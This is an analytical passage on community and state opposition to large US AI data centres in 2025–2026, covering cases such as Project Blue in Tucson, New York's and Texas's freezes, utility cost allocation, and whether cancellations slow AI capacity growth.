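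A campus planned for Oracle in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, as part of OpenAI's Stargate data-centre programme, ran into several of these bodies within months. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026) follow the case through the official filings in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*. The developers wanted two gas-fired power plants on the site, each limited to just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level at which stricter rules apply. The state environment department found that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. It received about 7,155 comments, ordered a public hearing and postponed its decision by three months.

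Oracle then switched to cleaner fuel cells, but these still needed gas, and the State Land Office had refused to let the pipeline cross state land. In May 2026 federal energy regulators opened a full review of the route. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect no power there before 2029. They write that organised opposition slowed every step. The company also made opposition easier by designing its plants so close to the legal limit that officials had a good reason to object.

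### Project Blue

In June 2025 the supervisors of Pima County, Arizona, voted to sell 290 acres just outside Tucson to the developer Beale Infrastructure. Beale planned up to ten data centre buildings there under the name Project Blue. The City of Tucson's *Project Blue* page put the cost of the first phase at $3.6 billion, and New Project Media's *ZONING* report named Amazon's cloud business as the intended user.

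Beale wanted the city to annex the land so that it could cool the computers with city water, and offered to spend $100 million expanding Tucson's system for reusing waste water. On 6 August, after weeks of angry public meetings, the city council unanimously refused. AZ Luminaria (2025) pointed out at the time that the county's land sale still stood, so Beale could build outside the city.

Beale kept the same site. According to The Copper Courier, it switched from water cooling to air cooling and negotiated a contract with Tucson Electric Power, the local utility, for nearly 300 megawatts. The contract needed approval from the Arizona Corporation Commission, which regulates the state's utilities. Opponents travelled to Phoenix for the hearing, where the commissioners heard two hours of mostly hostile testimony, the Arizona Daily Star reported. On 3 December the commission approved the contract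 four to one.

The commission had a narrower decision to make than the council, because it had to judge only whether the contract met its rules and protected the utility's other customers, not whether Tucson should have a data centre. One commissioner, Lea Márquez Peterson, said in a statement from the Arizona Corporation Commission (2025) that the utility "has an obligation to serve all customers within their territory". On that view, a data centre with a legal site has much the same claim to electricity as any other customer.

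The state's attorney general, Kris Mayes, asked the commission to reconsider, and it refused. Mayes then announced plans to appeal, according to the Arizona Attorney General's Office. The builders did not wait for the result, and had cleared the desert scrub by October 2026. *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply* (Kunichoff, 2026) reports that the project's wells are in place, with permits to pump about 31 million gallons of groundwater a year. Beale says the first phase could be complete by the end of 2028.

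The council controlled only one of the things Beale needed, and Beale found a substitute. The refusal therefore changed how Beale would cool the buildings and probably delayed the project by a few months. Tucson lost the $100 million investment and the chance to set conditions on the project through the development agreement it had been negotiating. The council may still have been right to refuse if it cared most about the city's water.

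Opponents did win some smaller changes. In September 2025 the county put a time limit on new secrecy agreements with developers, but older ones stayed in force, including one for a previously unreported data centre, as Ferguson (2026) revealed a year later in *Another secret data center*. In July 2026 a Tucson recycling business stopped supplying water to the construction crews after a public backlash (Cree 2026, *Tucson business halts water sales to Project Blue contractor*). Luders's theory explains why this direct pressure worked. A local business can lose its neighbours as customers, and it gives up only one contract by yielding. Beale, by contrast, had its whole investment at stake, and construction continued.

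### A win at Manassas and a defeat in Michigan

Opponents won outright near Manassas National Battlefield Park in Virginia in early July 2026, when the developer QTS abandoned a 2,100-acre data centre site it had spent years planning. The site was more than seven times the size of Project Blue. S&P Global credits both local protests and legal challenges. The lawsuits probably mattered more, because a developer can wait out a demonstration but finds it difficult to borrow money for a site it may lose in court. The opponents also had a Civil War battlefield to defend, which few communities have.

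People in Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, but construction began a few weeks later anyway, according to Fortune (2026). Developers have also begun to sue when they are refused permission, and TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* reports that they have had some success.

### How many projects opponents have stopped

The national figures come from organisations with something to sell, and none of them has much reason to play down the opposition. Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, an AI intelligence company, and charges for its full reports. Heatmap Pro sells market intelligence about contested energy projects and data centres. Relae, formerly Carbon Direct, is a climate company whose possible clients presumably include developers.

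| Who counted | Period | Projects | Announced value | What they counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | 48 | $156 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Relae | July–September 2026 | 16 | $64 billion | Stopped |
| Heatmap Pro | July–September 2026 | Not given | About $130 billion | Cancelled |
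| Heatmap Pro | January–September 2026 | Not given | At least $260 billion | Cancelled |

The two estimates for the third quarter differ by a factor of two. Heatmap News, in *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026), considers even its own figure too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose their cost. But the disclosed costs are the ones developers announced, and some of those developers had no customer or financing. The number of cancelled projects is a safer guide than their dollar value. Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026) reports that Relae counted seven cancellations in the third quarter of 2025 and 16 a year later.

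Delayed projects can also still go ahead. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported in February that Sightline Climate, another research firm, had only nine outright cancellations in its database. Project Blue would have looked like a cancellation in August 2025.

Local governments stopped 11 of the 16 projects in Relae's breakdown, formally turning down seven and blocking four with zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five, according to McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*. Officials may have influenced those withdrawals too, because Knuhtsen and colleagues find that developers increasingly pull out before a vote they expect to lose, so that other counties can't cite the refusal.

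### Freezes by towns and states

Some places now refuse data centres before anyone proposes one. Santa Fe County in New Mexico adopted an 18-month moratorium in June 2026. Independence County in Arkansas froze data centres until the end of 2031 to protect its water supply, although Data Center Watch found no specific proposal there. A moratorium like this has almost no effect on the industry at first, but it leaves companies with one fewer place to build later.

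On 14 July 2026 New York became the first state to freeze new large data centres, for up to a year. *New York freezes new data centres for a year* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the threshold as 50 megawatts, about a sixth of what Project Blue will draw. The legislature had already passed its own one-year moratorium, but Governor Kathy Hochul acted without it, according to *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State* (Hughes, 2026). The freeze halted $10 billion of development, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). By that month lawmakers in 14 other states had considered similar bills. Six had failed, and the governor of Maine, which had less than five megawatts of data centres planned, had vetoed another.

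Texas matters far more to the industry. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott halted approvals for data centres to join the state's main grid until officials had audited the projects (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). Developers had asked to connect an estimated 474 gigawatts (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). That is more than five times the highest demand the grid has ever met.

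Most of those requests were for projects that would never be built. Knuhtsen and colleagues dismiss about three-quarters of an earlier total of 410 gigawatts as "phantom" demand. An audit that removes such requests could help the serious developers behind them in the queue, which may be why industry leaders welcomed it. *Data center audit lacks specifics* (Cobler, 2026) reports that policy experts doubted the audit would curb growth. The order can therefore please both voters who want fewer data centres and companies that want to build them sooner.

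### Who pays for the power lines

Lorraine McAvoy, a resident, said the cost of grid improvements "goes to the people, the consumers of the utility" (reprinted in Fortune, 2026). New Hampshire's voters had the same worry in 1978, when the charge for construction work in progress (CWIP) made them pay for a reactor that might never run. The fear now is that customers will pay for a power plant whose main user might never arrive, or might leave.

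Suppose a utility that serves 500,000 households builds lines and a power plant for one data centre, and has to collect $100 million a year for 20 years to cover the cost. As long as the data centre pays the $100 million, the households owe nothing extra. If it closes after five years and no other customer takes its place, each household has to pay $200 a year for the remaining 15 years.

Regulators can shift that risk back to very large users by charging them a special rate. The user typically signs a long contract, pays a minimum bill even if it takes less power than it ordered, and owes a fee if it leaves early. With a 15-year minimum bill, the households in the example would be exposed for only the last five years. Texas screens large users earlier in the process. A 2025 law makes them pay at least $100,000 for a connection study, accept cuts in supply and prove that they control their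 site.

Arizona handled Project Blue with a separate contract between the utility and the developer. In another statement from the Arizona Corporation Commission (2025), its vice chairman, Nick Myers, invoked the principle that "growth pays for growth". The majority accepted the utility's assurance that other customers would not pay for new plants or lines. Attorney General Kris Mayes objected that the two companies had set the price in private. *Attorney General Kris Mayes Contests Utility Regulators Hasty Approval* (Arizona Attorney General's Office) calls that arrangement a "dangerous recipe for massive price hikes". Mayes also complained that the published contract was heavily redacted and that the City of Tucson never got to question the utility's witnesses. The assurance may be sound, but that depends on the length of the contract and the size of the minimum bill, which outsiders can't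 check.

Seabrook's owner went bankrupt partly because it could not charge customers for the plant before it was running. The companies behind data centres are much richer, and some can cover such costs themselves. Meta has agreed to cover the full cost of a dedicated power plant for one of its sites. If large users everywhere did the same, opponents would get what they wanted on bills, but they would no longer have one of their best reasons for refusing data centres.

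### Bills and water, or the dangers of AI?

Opponents mostly object to how a data centre would affect the place where they live. Data Center Watch's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, found them "largely motivated by local concerns", such as higher bills, water use, noise, property values and the loss of green space. About a year later, the group's *Q1 2026* (2026) reported that the statewide and national groups that had joined them were concerned with energy, water, land and electricity prices. Neither list includes the fear that AI will escape human control.

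The two groups overlap somewhat. People at the October walkout outside OpenAI carried signs about water as well as big technology companies, and some residents surely dislike AI for several reasons. But the two groups want different things. Quieter fans, a closed cooling system or a site 50 miles away could satisfy a neighbour, but not somebody who expects the computers inside to help build a dangerous AI.

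The local campaigns are also far bigger. Data Center Watch identified 843 opposition groups in 49 states by mid-2026, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), and one petition against a project in Tennessee drew more than 500,000 signatures. By comparison, Stop AI could bring about 20 people to City Hall. Groups worried about AI's dangers have good reason to join fights over water and bills, just as Seabrook's opponents joined the fight over CWIP, but their new allies may stop campaigning when the developer offers a better deal.

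### Do blocked sites slow AI down?

Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that cancelled projects hardly affect how much capacity gets built. In the six months to June 2026, their firm, SemiAnalysis, changed its year-end forecast for the capacity that the largest technology companies build for themselves by only about 1%, and its forecast for rented capacity by less than 5%. They say that the cancelled projects had mostly not ordered equipment or secured a grid connection, and that serious developers keep land in several places. SemiAnalysis sells these forecasts to technology companies and investors, so it has an interest in calling rival estimates worthless. But the property company CBRE found much the same. According to Data Center Frontier's report on CBRE's figures, a record 7,481 megawatts were under construction in the main North American markets in the first half of 2026, about 25% more than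 a year earlier.

Those figures can't settle the question, because they describe buildings that got their permits some time ago. A data centre can take more than four years from land purchase to completion, so most projects that counties refused in 2026 would have opened in 2028 or later. The figures also stop before the third quarter, when half of the cancellations Heatmap counted for the year occurred and New York and Texas imposed their freezes.

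Developers can protect themselves against local refusals by applying in several places. Suppose each county takes a year to decide and has a 50% chance of refusing. A developer that tries one county at a time will wait two years on average for an approval. If it applies in four counties at once, it has a 94% chance of at least one approval in the first year. This works only while the counties decide independently. A statewide freeze rules out all four, and a national one would leave only sites in other countries. In November, Planetizen reported that some leading House Democrats wanted a national moratorium.

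Delays to large projects that already have a customer probably slow AI development more than the many early cancellations do. CBRE found that only 1.4% of capacity in its main markets was vacant, and that customers had already leased 80% of what was under construction. An AI company whose campus is delayed by two years, as OpenAI's may be in New Mexico, can't easily rent another one. But its competitors can keep building, and so far most refusals seem to have moved data centres rather than reduced their number.

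In southern Arizona, for example, the arguments spread to Marana, Sahuarita and Cochise County while Project Blue's builders were clearing their land. SpaceX wants to build a $50 billion AI data centre near Willcox, a small town in Cochise County. That is about 14 times the cost of Project Blue's first phase. Migoya (2026) reports in *SpaceX proposes massive data center in Southern Arizona* that the data centre would be the largest in the state. Davis (2026) reports in *Cochise County staff backs SpaceX’s $50B AI data center near Willcox* that county staff have recommended a permit despite heavy public opposition, and that the hearing is on 9 December.
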